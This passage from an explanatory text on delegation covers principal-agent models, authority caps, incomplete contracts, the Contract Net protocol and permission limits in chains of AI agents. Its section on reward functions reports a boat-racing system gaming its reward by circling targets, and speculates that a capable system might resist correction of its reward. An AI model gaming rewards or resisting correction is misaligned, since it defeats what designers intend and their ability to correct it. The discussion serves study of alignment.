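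This helps explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when employers could measure some of the work. Holmström and Milgrom observe that contracts for home remodelling rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and very disruptive. In their model, such a reward would shift the builder's effort away from things the homeowner can't measure, such as attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those things, the best contract pays a fixed sum, even to a builder who doesn't mind risk.

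The result depends on people being willing to do some work without extra pay. Holmström and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy working up to a point and will divide this effort between tasks as the employer asks. If Petra disliked even the first hour, Hugh would get neither apples nor pruning by paying her a fixed salary.

Holmström and Milgrom support the theory with evidence from fast food. Franchisees of chains such as McDonald's and Burger King paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest. Managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay. They argue that a franchisee can safely have a strong incentive to sell burgers because she also owns the restaurant's long-term value, and so has a reason to look after it. The pattern fits the theory, but franchisees and managers may differ in other ways, such as their willingness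 to take risks.

An employer can also change the job instead of the pay. Hugh could hire one person to pick apples and pay her by the tonne, and another to prune on a fixed salary. Or he could forbid Petra to work for other growers during the day. Holmström and Milgrom argue that such restrictions matter most when the employer can't measure the work. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom to run personal errands at work than an official on a fixed salary, because the commission already gives her a reason to get back to selling.

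### Permission instead of pay

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes how his research moved from narrow models of pay to a broader view of how firms create incentives. One problem he studied early in his career, in work from 1977 and 1984, involves no performance pay, and the principal decides only which choices the agent may make.

Suppose Hugh has to decide how many new trees to plant this winter. The right number depends on how many of the old ones are diseased, which Petra can tell and Hugh can't. As far as he knows, the right number could be anything from 0 to 1,000, with every number equally likely. Petra loves new varieties, so she always wants to plant 200 more trees than is right for Hugh.

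It is easier to count in thousands, so the right number lies between 0 and 1, and Petra wants 0.2 more. Hugh's loss is the square of the error, which makes large mistakes much worse than small ones. He has three options:

- *He decides alone.* His best guess is the middle, 0.5. The average squared distance from the middle of a range of length 1 is 1/12, so he loses about 0.083 on average.
- *He gives Petra full discretion.* She always plants 0.2 too many, so he loses 0.2² = 0.04.
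- *He lets her choose any number up to a cap.* She plants 0.2 too many until she reaches the cap, and then plants exactly that number.

The best cap equals the average of the right numbers in the cases where it stops her, because the average is the best single guess when the loss is the square of the error. A cap of *k* stops her when the right number is between *k* − 0.2 and 1. The average of those numbers is (*k* + 0.8)/2, which equals *k* when *k* is 0.8. Hugh should therefore let her plant up to 800 trees.

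With this cap, Hugh loses 0.04 whenever the right number is below 0.6, which happens in 60 per cent of cases. In the other 40 per cent, the right number is between 0.6 and 1 and Petra plants 0.8, so the average squared error is 0.4²/12, or about 0.013. His average loss overall is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.013, or about 0.029.

| Right number of trees | Petra plants without a cap | Petra plants with the cap | Hugh's loss without a cap | Hugh's loss with the cap |
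|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 500 | 500 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 700 | 900 | 800 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The cap helps even though it sometimes leads to too few trees. Hugh doesn't need a minimum, because Petra never wants to plant fewer than he would.

If Petra wanted 300 extra trees, Hugh would do slightly better to decide alone than to give her full discretion, but a cap of 700 would be better than either. If she wanted 500 extra, the best cap would be 500. She would then always plant exactly 500, so Hugh would gain nothing by asking her.

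Other economists have tested how far this result extends. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, give conditions under which the best rule lets the agent choose freely within a single range, which hold when her preferences are close enough to the principal's. Hugh may not know how strongly Petra feels about new varieties. *Delegation and discretion* finds that an agent should get less discretion when there is a greater risk that her tastes differ from the principal's. The tighter limits also prevent a trustworthy agent from doing some things the principal would have liked. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, shows that one cap for every type of agent is best if the principal is sufficiently averse to large errors. Otherwise, he may do better by offering several sets of terms and seeing which one the agent picks.

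A limit on discretion can also affect how hard an agent works. In *Delegation with Endogenous States* by Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon, the agent's effort influences which decision is right. The principal may then limit the agent's choices to make her work harder, even though this prevents her from adapting fully to what happens.

All of this assumes Hugh keeps his word. If Petra plants 500 trees under the cap, he can work out that the right number was 300, and he will be tempted to have 200 of them dug up. If she expects him to do this, she will ask for more trees to begin with, and he will no longer be able to work out the right number from her request.

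Hugh could combine permission with pay. Suppose money and losses are on the same scale, and Petra's loss is the square of the distance from her own preferred number. If Hugh paid her 0.4 for every unit by which she stayed below 1, she would always choose the right number. But he would pay 0.2 on average to avoid a loss of 0.04. He could recover the money by cutting her salary, but only if she accepted the cut. *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) models a principal who can't fully commit himself, and finds that aligning the agent completely and then delegating to her is possible but never optimal.

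Foerster and Habermacher (2025) also let the agent offer the principal a side payment for the right to decide. If Petra wanted 400 extra trees, Hugh would rather decide alone than give her full discretion, since he would lose 0.083 instead of 0.16. But she would lose about 0.243 if he decided alone and nothing if she decided. She could pay him 0.1 for the right to choose, and both would be better off.

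### Formal and real authority

Hugh owns the orchard and can overrule Petra on anything. But if he signs whatever she puts in front of him, she decides in practice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Who has real authority depends on who has the information. Giving an agent more real authority encourages her to take initiative, but the principal loses some control.

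*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that an agent in this model has less reason to find things out if the principal has both the right to overrule her and the knowledge to do it well. Suppose Petra would need three weeks to find out which rootstocks resist a new disease. If there is an even chance that Hugh will study the question himself and overrule her, she has an even chance of wasting those weeks. He might get better research from her by staying ignorant, because she could then trust him not to interfere.

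Ignorance has a drawback, since Hugh would also miss the purple apples. Still, the model shows why a principal may have the right to dismiss or overrule an agent but hardly ever know when to use it. A cap on the number of trees avoids some of this difficulty, because Hugh can count trees without knowing anything about disease.

### Who decides when the contract is silent

In theory, Hugh and Petra could write a "complete contingent contract" that set out what she must do, and what he must pay, in every possible circumstance. In practice, there are many reasons why people don't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect several from economics and law, which for the orchard might be:

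- Nobody thinks of everything. Neither Hugh nor Petra has heard of the beetle that will arrive next summer.
- Thinking and drafting take time. A clause about hail in September may not be worth the lawyer's fee.
- A court could not check some terms. Hugh could write "prune well" into the contract, but he would struggle to prove that Petra hadn't.
- The parties may prefer to wait. They could leave the price of a new cold store open until they know whether they need one, or expect a court to settle any dispute with better information.
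- Someone may have a reason to keep quiet. If Petra asked for a clause about canker, Hugh might guess that she had already seen some.

Agreements that look complete usually aren't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore argue that ownership largely settles who decides in such gaps, since the owner of an asset may decide how to use it whenever the contract doesn't say. In their view, ownership should go to the person whose decisions matter most to the joint profit but can't be written into the contract. If the orchard's success depends mainly on Petra's daily care, both of them might be better off if she bought it.

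The parties can also renegotiate, but by then one of them may be in a weak position. Once Petra has moved her family to the village, Hugh can more easily refuse her a raise. Economists call this the "hold-up problem". Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that rational parties could solve it with sufficiently elaborate contracts, without describing every event in advance. Hart and Moore replied that such contracts fail if the parties can't rule out renegotiating them too.

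Courts and customs fill other gaps by adding implied terms, and in some relationships the law also imposes duties of loyalty. Nobody has to tell Petra, for example, not to sell the tractor. These terms and duties make it much easier for people to sign short contracts with strangers, because both sides have a rough idea of how an outsider would settle a dispute. Falcone and Castelfranchi explained open delegation mainly by the client's limited knowledge, but implied terms also help explain why a client can safely leave so much open.

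### Reward functions as contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collected these reasons because they saw the same problem in AI. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns points to what a system does, and the system learns to do what scores well. OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing game and rewarded it with the game's points. The system learned to score highly by circling a group of targets without finishing the race.

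Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this reward function to an incomplete contract. Like people who write contracts, designers can't think of every situation. Some of what they want would cost too much to specify, and they don't yet know how to turn some of it into a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, and that researchers should look for the best incomplete reward instead of a perfect one.

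The multitask model suggests how. A designer may think of fetching coffee as a single task, but it also includes not hurting anyone on the way. The designer of a self-driving car can fairly easily reward it for arriving quickly, but rewarding it for letting other drivers merge is much harder. A strong reward for speed could therefore make the car less likely to let others merge, just as a share of the crop could make Petra neglect the pruning. The designer might do better to weaken the reward for speed, even though passengers want to arrive quickly.

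Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also ask what it would mean to "sell the firm" to an AI system. If a program labels photographs for a social network, its designers could reward it for the network's wider success, including revenue and publicity, as well as for correct labels. This would help if a label that offended people also drove users away. But revenue is also an incomplete measure of what people value, and a program that could influence it in many ways would have more opportunities to raise it by the wrong means.

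Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take their main proposal from law. Suppose someone pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed if she broke it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no incentive to avoid it. They conjecture that any robust solution will require AI systems to consult human norms outside the reward function, as the worker does with norms outside her contract.

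They propose a system that can work out what people would think in each case, rather than one with a fixed list of norms, which they think would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. If the boxes contain medical equipment for badly injured people, nobody will care about the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred to the patients. Language models are now much better at this kind of judgement than the systems of 2018 were. But the worker avoids the vase partly because she would suffer for breaking it, so a system also needs some reason to act on that judgement.

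*Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) also compares incomplete contracts to rewards that may be wrong. The comparison may be limited because Petra arrives with her own goals and Hugh has to give her a reason to pursue his, while a designer seems able to give a system the right goal from the start. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield answer that once the reward differs from what the designer wants, the system and the designer are pursuing different things, much as Hugh and Petra are. In what they call a more speculative part of their argument, they suggest that a sufficiently capable system might even resist a correction to its reward, so that people would have to "buy it out" of the old one, as they might a contractor.

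### Three places where a goal can go wrong

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe delegation to people and to AI systems as a sequence of three steps. The principal has to identify his goal, convey it to the agent, and rely on her to turn it into suitable actions. The goal can go wrong at each step, even if the agent is perfectly loyal:

- *Identifying the goal.* Hugh asks for the biggest possible crop, but he really wants a steady income for his children. Petra delivers a huge crop by exhausting the trees.
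- *Conveying the goal.* Hugh tells Petra to "get rid of the old stock", meaning last year's cider. She thinks he means the old rootstock and digs up forty trees.
- *Carrying it out.* Petra understands that Hugh wants healthier trees, but she prunes them in the wrong month and they become diseased.

The models of pay and permission leave out the first two steps. In these models, Hugh knows what he wants, and Petra knows it too but would rather do something else. Paying her a larger share of the crop would not have saved the forty trees, and might have made her dig them up faster.

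In Korinek and Balwit's example of a failure at the second step, a man tells his phone to "call Jon" late at night, and it wakes his boss instead of calling his brother, who is listed in his contacts as Jonathan. In 2022 they thought AI systems would probably be unable to resolve such ambiguities by common sense. That now seems too pessimistic about simple cases like this one, though people still misunderstand each other, and there is no reason to think machines won't.

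They also point out that an agent needs discretion to be useful, even though discretion lets her act on her own preferences. A principal who gets everything he wants can still harm other people, so Korinek and Balwit distinguish "direct alignment" with the operator of a system from "social alignment" with everyone it affects. If Petra's spraying kills the neighbour's bees, the model would not include the bees in either Hugh's losses or hers.

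### Goals that the models take as given

Korinek and Balwit observe that principal-agent theory takes both parties' goals as given, which is why it can be precise about discretion. Once Petra's preference for extra trees is expressed as a number, Hugh can calculate the best cap. But that number, and therefore the cap of 800, would be the same whether she acquired the preference through twenty years of growing apples or because a nursery secretly pays her for every tree she orders.

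The difference would matter a great deal to the philosophers who discussed whether a desire is a person's own. It would also matter to Hugh, because he could end the nursery's payments, and Petra might then want as many trees as he does. One can use the theory to compare the two situations, but only after noticing that her preference has a cause.

The theory also doesn't explain how someone comes to care about another person's goal. With a share of 0.5, Petra works for a larger crop because half of it is hers. In the terms used for the house sale, she has adopted Hugh's goal for the sake of her pay. A real manager might become attached to the orchard and start getting up for the frost without any share. An economist could describe this as a fall in her cost of effort, but that wouldn't explain why it fell.

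Principals often try to bring about such changes. Korinek and Balwit mention parents who instil goals in their children, and managers and military leaders who try to inspire the people under them. They think incentives and programming are more alike than they seem, because an employer uses incentives to work around goals he can't rewrite. The comparison is useful, but it leaves out consent. Petra can read her contract and turn it down, but if Hugh could rewrite her preferences, she might never have the chance to refuse, and she might be glad of the change afterwards.

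Sometimes it isn't clear whose goals to take as given. Korinek and Balwit are willing to say that an organisation pursues goals when this is a useful way to describe it. Jensen and Meckling think it is a mistake to treat a firm as a person with intentions, because they regard it as a legal fiction that connects many separate contracts. If Hugh had inherited the orchard with two sisters, and they ran it as a company, Petra's contract might be with the company. One sister might want to sell the land in five years and the other to keep it for her grandchildren. Petra would need to know whose wishes counted before she could decide how many trees to plant.

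## The Contract Net: computers that announce, bid for and subdivide tasks

Hugh had to find only one manager for his orchard. When a task needs many workers, somebody also has to decide who does which part. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) addresses this problem for networks of computers, which it calls "nodes", by defining standard messages they use to find one another and agree on who does what.

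*Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) explains why no node is in charge of all the others. A central controller would have an overview of the work, but the other nodes would have to wait while it dealt with their requests, and the whole network would stop if it broke down. Sending data also takes longer than computing with it, so the nodes can't keep one another informed of everything and have to share out the work while each has only part of the information.

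### From announcement to termination

A node with a task to hand over becomes the task's manager and sends the other nodes a *task announcement*, which has four main parts. Smith's example comes from a simulated system that maps vehicle traffic from the signals its sensors pick up. The manager has no sensors, so it needs nodes that have them.

| Part of the announcement | Purpose | Smith's example |
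|---|---|---|
| Eligibility specification | says who may bid | nodes in area A that have a sensor |
| Task abstraction | describes the task briefly | collecting signals for a manager at a given latitude and longitude |
| Bid specification | says what a bid must contain | the bidder's position, and the name and type of each sensor |
| Expiration time | sets the deadline for bids | 17:30 on 28 February 1979 |

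The brief description lets a node compare tasks. In Smith's example, the sensor nodes choose the nearest manager because communication is easier over short distances. Each node waits until just before the nearest known manager's deadline for bids, in case a closer manager sends an announcement, and then bids.

A *bid* gives the information the manager requested about the bidder's abilities. Only idle nodes may bid, and their bids are binding. The manager ranks the bids by its own criteria, such as how well the sensors are spread over the area. It can accept a satisfactory bid at once, or reject every bid and announce the task again later.

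The manager sends an *award* to tell the bidder that it is now the contractor and to give it the information it needs to start. In Smith's example, a node offers three sensors and the manager requests two of them. The contractor can send *interim reports* during the work, and it sends a *final report* with the result. The manager can also end the contract early with a *termination* message, and the contractor then stops the work and cancels any subcontracts. The protocol has no corresponding message that lets a contractor resign.

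If nobody bids, the manager can ask the nodes to report immediately whether they are busy, ineligible or have ranked other tasks higher. It can then wait, or relax its requirements if they are all ineligible. A manager that has already identified a suitable node can skip the bidding and send it an award directly, which the node may refuse. When the network is very busy, the process can run in reverse, with idle nodes announcing their availability to managers.

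A node is a "manager" or "contractor" only within a particular contract, so it can be both at once. A contractor may split its task, announce the parts and manage the nodes that win them. It doesn't need the first manager's permission. By contrast, a Californian broker needs the seller's consent to delegate his powers, except in a few cases.

### Mapping the ships in a strait

This example simplifies Davis and Smith's traffic system and uses invented numbers. A "monitor" node has to map the ships in a strait 100 km long. It asks three nodes to bid for the task of mapping part of the strait and to include their positions. They bid from 20, 45 and 80 km from the western end. The monitor awards the western half of the strait to the node at 20 km (West) and the eastern half to the node at 80 km (East).

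West has no sensors, so it announces the task of collecting signals in its half. Each sensor can detect ships up to 15 km away. Three nodes bid:

| Bidder's position | Part of the western half it covers |
|---|---|
| 12 km | 0 to 27 km |
| 22 km | 7 to 37 km |
| 38 km | 23 to 50 km |

The node at 22 km covers the longest stretch and would be the best choice if West could pick only one. But the other two together cover the whole western half, so West awards contracts to them.

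When the sensors detect a ship, West awards another node the task of describing it. That node splits the task again, into classifying the ship, locating it and tracking it. (Davis and Smith also have a layer of nodes that combine related signals before passing them on.) The result is a tree of goals, in which each goal is a subgoal of the one it is indented under:

- Map the ships in the strait (the monitor)
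  - Map the western half (West)
    - Collect signals from 0 to 27 km (the sensor node at 12 km)
    - Collect signals from 23 to 50 km (the sensor node at 38 km)
    - Describe the ship (a further node)
      - Classify it
      - Locate it
      - Track it
  - Map the eastern half (East)
    - Subgoals of the same kinds as in the west

West is the monitor's contractor and the manager of three other nodes. The tasks pass down the tree and the results pass back up.

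### Subgoals that must all succeed, and subgoals that are alternatives

The monitor needs both halves of the map, so if either West or East fails, the monitor fails too. Computer scientists call this arrangement an AND. Other subgoals are alternatives, which they call an OR. For example, a node might be able to classify a ship from the signals it already has, or it might request more from the sensor nodes.

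The arrangement of subgoals greatly affects reliability. Suppose each subgoal succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others. A goal that needs three of them succeeds with probability 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. If a goal has two alternative subgoals, it fails only when both fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1², or 99 per cent. Splitting a task into more necessary parts can therefore make it more likely to fail. The Contract Net offers some protection, because a manager that detects a contractor's failure can announce the task again.

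Some subgoals also have to wait for others. For example, a node can't track a ship until another node has located it. Smith's managers keep a list of each subcontract's predecessors and don't announce the subcontract until its predecessors are complete.

Suppose classifying the ship takes 6 seconds, locating it takes 4, and the first tracking report takes another 5. One node working alone would need 15 seconds. Three nodes would need 9, because one can classify the ship while the others locate and then track it. A fourth node would save no time on these subgoals, since tracking would still have to wait until the ship had been located.

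Smith thinks the protocol works best when the subtasks are fairly independent. They should also be large, because there is little point in inviting bids for simple arithmetic.

### When every subgoal succeeds and the parent goal fails

Suppose West maps its half of the strait at noon and East maps the other half at ten past. A ferry that crosses from the western half to the eastern half at five past appears on both maps, so the monitor counts it twice. A tanker that crosses the other way at the same moment appears on neither. The overall map is wrong, even though each half was accurate when it was made and both West and East did what their contracts required.

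Smith assumes that all the nodes' clocks agree, but that doesn't help if the contracts don't specify what time the maps should show. The contracts lack a requirement that both maps show the same moment. Neither West nor East could have inferred this requirement from its own contract, because it concerns how the two maps relate to each other.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) names this distinction: a part's goals need "vertical alignment" with the higher goal and "horizontal alignment" with the goals of other parts where they overlap. In the strait, each map was useful to the monitor, but the two maps did not fit together.

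Managers can also make awards that are sensible individually but poor in combination. Davis and Smith imagine two managers, A and B, who rate the same two bidders on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Bidder X | Bidder Y |
|---|---|---|
| Manager A's rating | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Manager B's rating | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both managers rate X above Y. The ratings add up to 1.1 if A gets X and B gets Y, but to 1.6 if A gets Y and B gets X. Neither manager can work this out from its own ratings, and sharing all the ratings before every award could overload the network. Davis and Smith therefore accept some poor matches, and report that these did not seriously reduce overall performance in a small set of experiments.

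The protocol helps nodes distribute the parts of a task, but it offers little help with deciding how to divide the task. Davis and Smith say that good and bad decompositions are easy to recognise, but that there are few principles for producing a good one.

### A contract as a shared goal

d'Inverno and Luck (1996), in *Formalising the Contract Net as a Goal-Directed System*, restated the protocol in the terms they had used for the coffee cup and the robot, with a task as the goal that turns a node from an object into an agent. A contract consists of a task *t*, a manager *m* and a contractor *c*, with two conditions:

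- m ≠ c
- t ∈ goals(m) ∩ goals(c)

The first condition means a node can't make a contract with itself. The second means both nodes have the goal. An award adds *t* to the contractor's goals, and termination removes it. If the contractor had no other goal, it becomes a mere object again. The manager keeps the goal after terminating the contract, because the manager either has its own contract to pursue that goal or is the monitor that started the work.

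Smith's protocol does not specify where the first goal comes from or who is entitled to set it. For d'Inverno and Luck, the monitor is autonomous if it generated its own goal of mapping the strait. If it only passes on a goal it received, it is a manager like any other, and the goal may have come from outside the network, for example from a coastguard officer. The nodes could exchange the same messages in both cases, so an observer could not tell from the messages alone whether the monitor was autonomous.

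The formal version lets a node announce a task only if the node could not meet the eligibility requirements itself. In Smith's protocol, a busy node can also announce a task that it is able to do, and may do the task later if nobody bids.

It also leaves out decomposition. A manager must have a goal before announcing it, but no step has the manager split one goal into several. West worked out the subgoal of covering the first 27 km while planning how to map its half. The monitor did not give it this subgoal, and West has no motivations from which to generate one. In the terms used for Agnes's hedge, West has planning autonomy without goal autonomy.

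### Managers and submanagers inside one program

A single entity can also break down its own tasks. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) gives the example of going to a friend's house. People first set themselves larger subgoals, such as catching a bus, and then make the smaller decisions needed to reach them, rather than planning the trip one step at a time.

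In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton applied this idea to a program that learns to find a target in a maze. The top manager is responsible for the whole maze. Each manager at the next level is responsible for a quarter of it, each one below that for a quarter of a quarter, and so on. Managers at the middle levels can order the level below to move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring region, or to search the current one. Only the lowest level moves the program through the maze.

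Managers reward their submanagers only for obeying. Suppose a manager orders a move south when the target is to the west. A submanager that goes south earns its reward, although this doesn't help find the target. If it disobeys and happens to reach the target, it earns nothing. Dayan and Hinton call this "reward hiding". It lets the lower levels learn to carry out orders well before the higher levels have learned which orders to give.

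They also use "information hiding". A submanager doesn't receive the order its manager is trying to carry out, and the manager's superior doesn't receive details of how the manager carries it out. This reduces the number of situations each level has to learn about.

Dayan and Hinton compared the feudal program with an ordinary reinforcement learner in a 32-by-32 maze. The feudal program was slower at first, because its lower levels wasted many moves, but later it learned much faster. When they moved the target, the program kept searching the old location for a while, then explored efficiently because it had already learned to get around the maze. They made little effort to tune the learning settings, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

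Rewarding obedience also has drawbacks. Each submanager has to learn to carry out every order its manager might give, including useless ones. If a submanager had access to the higher goal, it could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. Instead, it learns to give only what Falcone and Castelfranchi call literal help. Bruno left the hedge tall because he understood that Agnes would want privacy, but under this reward scheme he would have had to cut it.

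### Bidders with goals of their own

The submanagers in the maze have no goals that compete with their orders, because Dayan and Hinton designed them to learn only from their managers' rewards. A manager who gives a subgoal to an independent entity also has to consider why the entity would accept it, and what the entity will do if the subgoal conflicts with its own goals. Hidden information also becomes riskier. It makes learning easier in the maze, but in the orchard it let Petra stay in bed during a frost.

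Chin and colleagues consider alignment between the parts critical when independent entities control them, and just as important when one entity controls them all. The ferry mistake supports the second claim because it required no conflict of interest. A contract telling both nodes to map the strait at noon could have prevented it, but that would not be enough if West had a reason to submit a false map.

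Davis and Smith designed the Contract Net for nodes that are "perfectly willing to accommodate one another", and managers treat bids as accurate. If a different company owned each node and earned money from its contracts, the sensor node at 22 km might report that it was at 12 km. It might also bid for as many tasks as possible and carry out only the most profitable.

In another paper, d'Inverno and Luck (1996) reject this assumption of benevolence for autonomous agents, which have to be given a reason to help, as Bill did when Anne wanted her table moved.

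Later researchers adapted the protocol for bidders like these. In 1993 the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm described a version for delivery companies, which base their bids on what an additional delivery would cost them. Suppose a delivery would cost one company €60. Another company already has a lorry passing the address, so it could make the delivery for an extra €20. Both companies gain if the first pays the second any price between those two figures.

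This gives the second company a reason to accept the work, but no reason to be honest about its costs. It could say that the delivery would cost €55 and keep most of the gain. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed a type of auction that removes this temptation in simple cases. In a delivery auction of this type, the lowest bidder wins but receives the amount of the second-lowest bid.

If the next-lowest bid is €50, the company with a cost of €20 receives €50 whether it bids €20 or €45, but it loses the job if it bids €55. Bidding below its cost could win it a job that loses money, so its best policy is to bid exactly €20. But this rule doesn't ensure that the winner delivers properly, and bidders can defeat it by agreeing in advance to bid high.

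Binding bids also cause difficulty when a contractor finds a much better job after winning a contract. In 1995 Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed an extension that sets in advance a contractor's penalty for not completing the task. Suppose the penalty is €15 and the company expects to make €30 from its current delivery. It would turn down another job worth €40, which would bring in only €25 after the penalty, but would leave for one worth €60. The first client would then have €15 but no delivery, and would be worse off if finding a replacement cost more than that. The client also needs some way to make the company pay.

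## A chain of AI agents: passing on parts of a task and the authority to do them

The nodes in the Contract Net could pass tasks on freely because none of them could do much besides mapping ships. An AI agent that combines a language model with an email account and a payment card can do far more, including things nobody wanted. When it passes part of a task to another agent, it usually also has to pass on some authority, meaning permission to act on the principal's behalf.

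Suppose Leila runs an association of school librarians and wants to hold a one-day conference for 80 people in May. She asks an AI agent, the coordinator, to organise it on a budget of £12,000. The coordinator delegates the room, the lunch and the speakers' travel to three other agents, and the lunch agent asks a fourth to compare menus. These four are subagents, meaning agents that take their tasks from another agent. Their goals form a tree like the one for the strait, with Leila's conference at the top.

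### Why delegation is more than splitting a task

The coordinator could split its task into "room, lunch, travel" without delegating any of it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind argue that delegating a task also means assigning responsibility and authority for it, judging the risk, finding an agent with the right abilities and monitoring the work. They think existing systems tend to neglect these steps and rely on simple rules that cope badly with surprises.

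They describe each delegation by who gives the task and who receives it, either of which may be a person or an AI system, and by a long list of other features. These matter most for the conference:

| Feature | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | how easily someone can check the result | Anyone can count the seats in a room, but it is hard to check whether a talk will be interesting |
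| Reversibility | how far someone can undo the effects | Leila can change a draft invitation, but not one that 2,000 members have received |
| Criticality | how bad a failure would be | having no room is worse than having no biscuits |
| Contextuality | how much background the agent needs, some of it sensitive | the lunch agent needs to know about allergies |
| Granularity | how broad the goal is | "arrange lunch", or "ask these three caterers for a price" |
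| Autonomy | how freely the agent may pursue subtasks | the room agent may choose the part of town |
| Monitoring | when the delegator checks | all the time, once a week, or when something goes wrong |

"Autonomy" in this list means the same as "discretion" in the house sale example. Falcone and Castelfranchi had already described how open a task can be, and most of the other features help a delegator decide how open it *should* be. For example, an agent can draft the invitation with hardly any supervision because Leila can correct it, but the agent should probably ask her before sending the invitation to all the members.

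### How finely to split the work

Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule, "contract-first decomposition", under which a delegator should hand over a task only if somebody can check the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complicated to check, the delegator should keep splitting the task until each part can be checked with the available methods.

"Arrange a good lunch" fails this test. The coordinator could instead ask for 80 meals, including 12 vegan and 3 gluten-free, delivered by 12.30 for no more than £2,400. Another program could check each requirement against the caterer's confirmation.

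The rule works less well for choosing a speaker. The coordinator could split "find an interesting speaker" into finding someone who has written a book, is free on the day and charges less than £800. All three are easy to check, but a speaker who meets them could still be dull. This replaces the goal with things that are easier to measure, much as paying Petra for apples would have drawn her away from pruning. Tomašev and colleagues accept that highly subjective tasks typically need a person to say what she wants, over several rounds of feedback, so Leila should choose the speaker.

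Splitting a task also has drawbacks. Every extra part needs a specification, an agent and a check, so below a certain size it is less work for the coordinator to do the job itself. Splitting can also hide a harmful task, because each part may look harmless on its own. One agent might collect the members' addresses, another copy the association's logo, and a third draft a reminder about unpaid fees. Each is ordinary conference work, but together they are most of what a fraudster needs. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people with bad intentions could split a task this way on purpose.

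In a chain, each agent has to check the work of the agent below it and report the result to the agent above. The coordinator has no agreement with the menu agent, so the lunch agent checks the menu agent's work and sends the coordinator a signed record of the check. The coordinator then checks the lunch agent's own work and whether it checked the menu agent's work properly. This saves Leila from inspecting five agents, but a careless check near the bottom can mislead everyone above it.

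### Instructions that each agent passes on without question

People who accept an authority often have a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions they carry out without thinking critically. For Milgram's volunteers, this range was alarmingly wide. According to Tomašev and colleagues, safety training and standing instructions set the limits of this zone in current AI systems, which comply with any request that does not clearly break a rule.

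In a chain, small misunderstandings can add up. Suppose Leila tells the coordinator not to waste money on lunch. The coordinator tells the lunch agent to keep lunch as cheap as possible, and the lunch agent tells the menu agent to find the cheapest menu for 80 people. The menu agent finds ham sandwiches at £2 each. None of the instructions was dangerous, and each was close to the one before it, but the last was far from what Leila meant.

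Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a request is permissible but ambiguous, and to question it or ask a person, which they call "cognitive friction". An agent that is too eager to please may comply without questioning the request, whether it comes from a person or another agent. But if five agents each send Leila eight questions a day, she will soon say yes to all 40 without reading them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest more friction where the stakes or the uncertainty are higher.

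This might not have prevented the ham sandwiches, because "find the cheapest menu" is clear to an agent that has seen nothing else. Only an agent that knew Leila's original words could have spotted the mistake. Passing on the reason for an instruction might help more than making the last agent suspicious, although it would share more of Leila's information with agents along the chain.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose "liability firebreaks" in long chains. At certain points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. For example, the lunch agent might have to ask Leila before paying the caterer a non-refundable deposit.

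### What a subagent may do

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, gives a rule for limiting authority along a chain. If *i* delegates to *j*, then everything *j* may do must lie within what *i* granted it. In slightly simplified notation:

permitted(j) ⊆ granted(i → j)

For the conference, the permissions might be:

- *Coordinator*: search the web, book a room, order food, book trains, email the speakers, read members' dietary needs, and spend up to £12,000
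- *Room agent*: search the web, book a room, and spend up to £5,000
- *Lunch agent*: search the web, order food, read members' dietary needs, and spend up to £3,000
- *Travel agent*: search the web, book trains, email the speakers, and spend up to £2,500
- *Menu agent*: search the web, and spend nothing

If the menu agent finds a bargain that ends in ten minutes, it still has to tell the lunch agent, because only the lunch agent can order the food.

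The formula compares a subagent's permissions only with the grant it received. Suppose the coordinator, which may not contact newspapers, tells a publicity agent that it may. The publicity agent would be within its grant, but authority would have grown along the way. Ferreira excludes this with a second condition. When several parties set limits that are not negotiable, an agent may do only what all of them permit:

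allowed = permitted by Leila ∩ permitted by the coordinator ∩ permitted by anyone else whose limits apply

Leila never permitted contact with newspapers, so the publicity agent can't contact them. The agents also have to respect limits set by outsiders. If Leila accepts any caterer but the university that owns the room allows only its own, the lunch agent has to use the university's caterer.

Permission to spend money is harder to pass on than permission to search the web, because whatever one agent spends comes out of a budget it shares with the others. If the coordinator gave the room, lunch and travel agents a limit of £12,000 each, none of them would have a higher limit than the coordinator, but together they could spend £36,000.

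The limits in the list avoid this because they add up to £10,500, which leaves £1,500 in reserve. But fixed shares are wasteful. If the best room costs £5,200 and lunch only £2,400, the room agent has to turn the room down or ask for more money, even though Leila can afford both.

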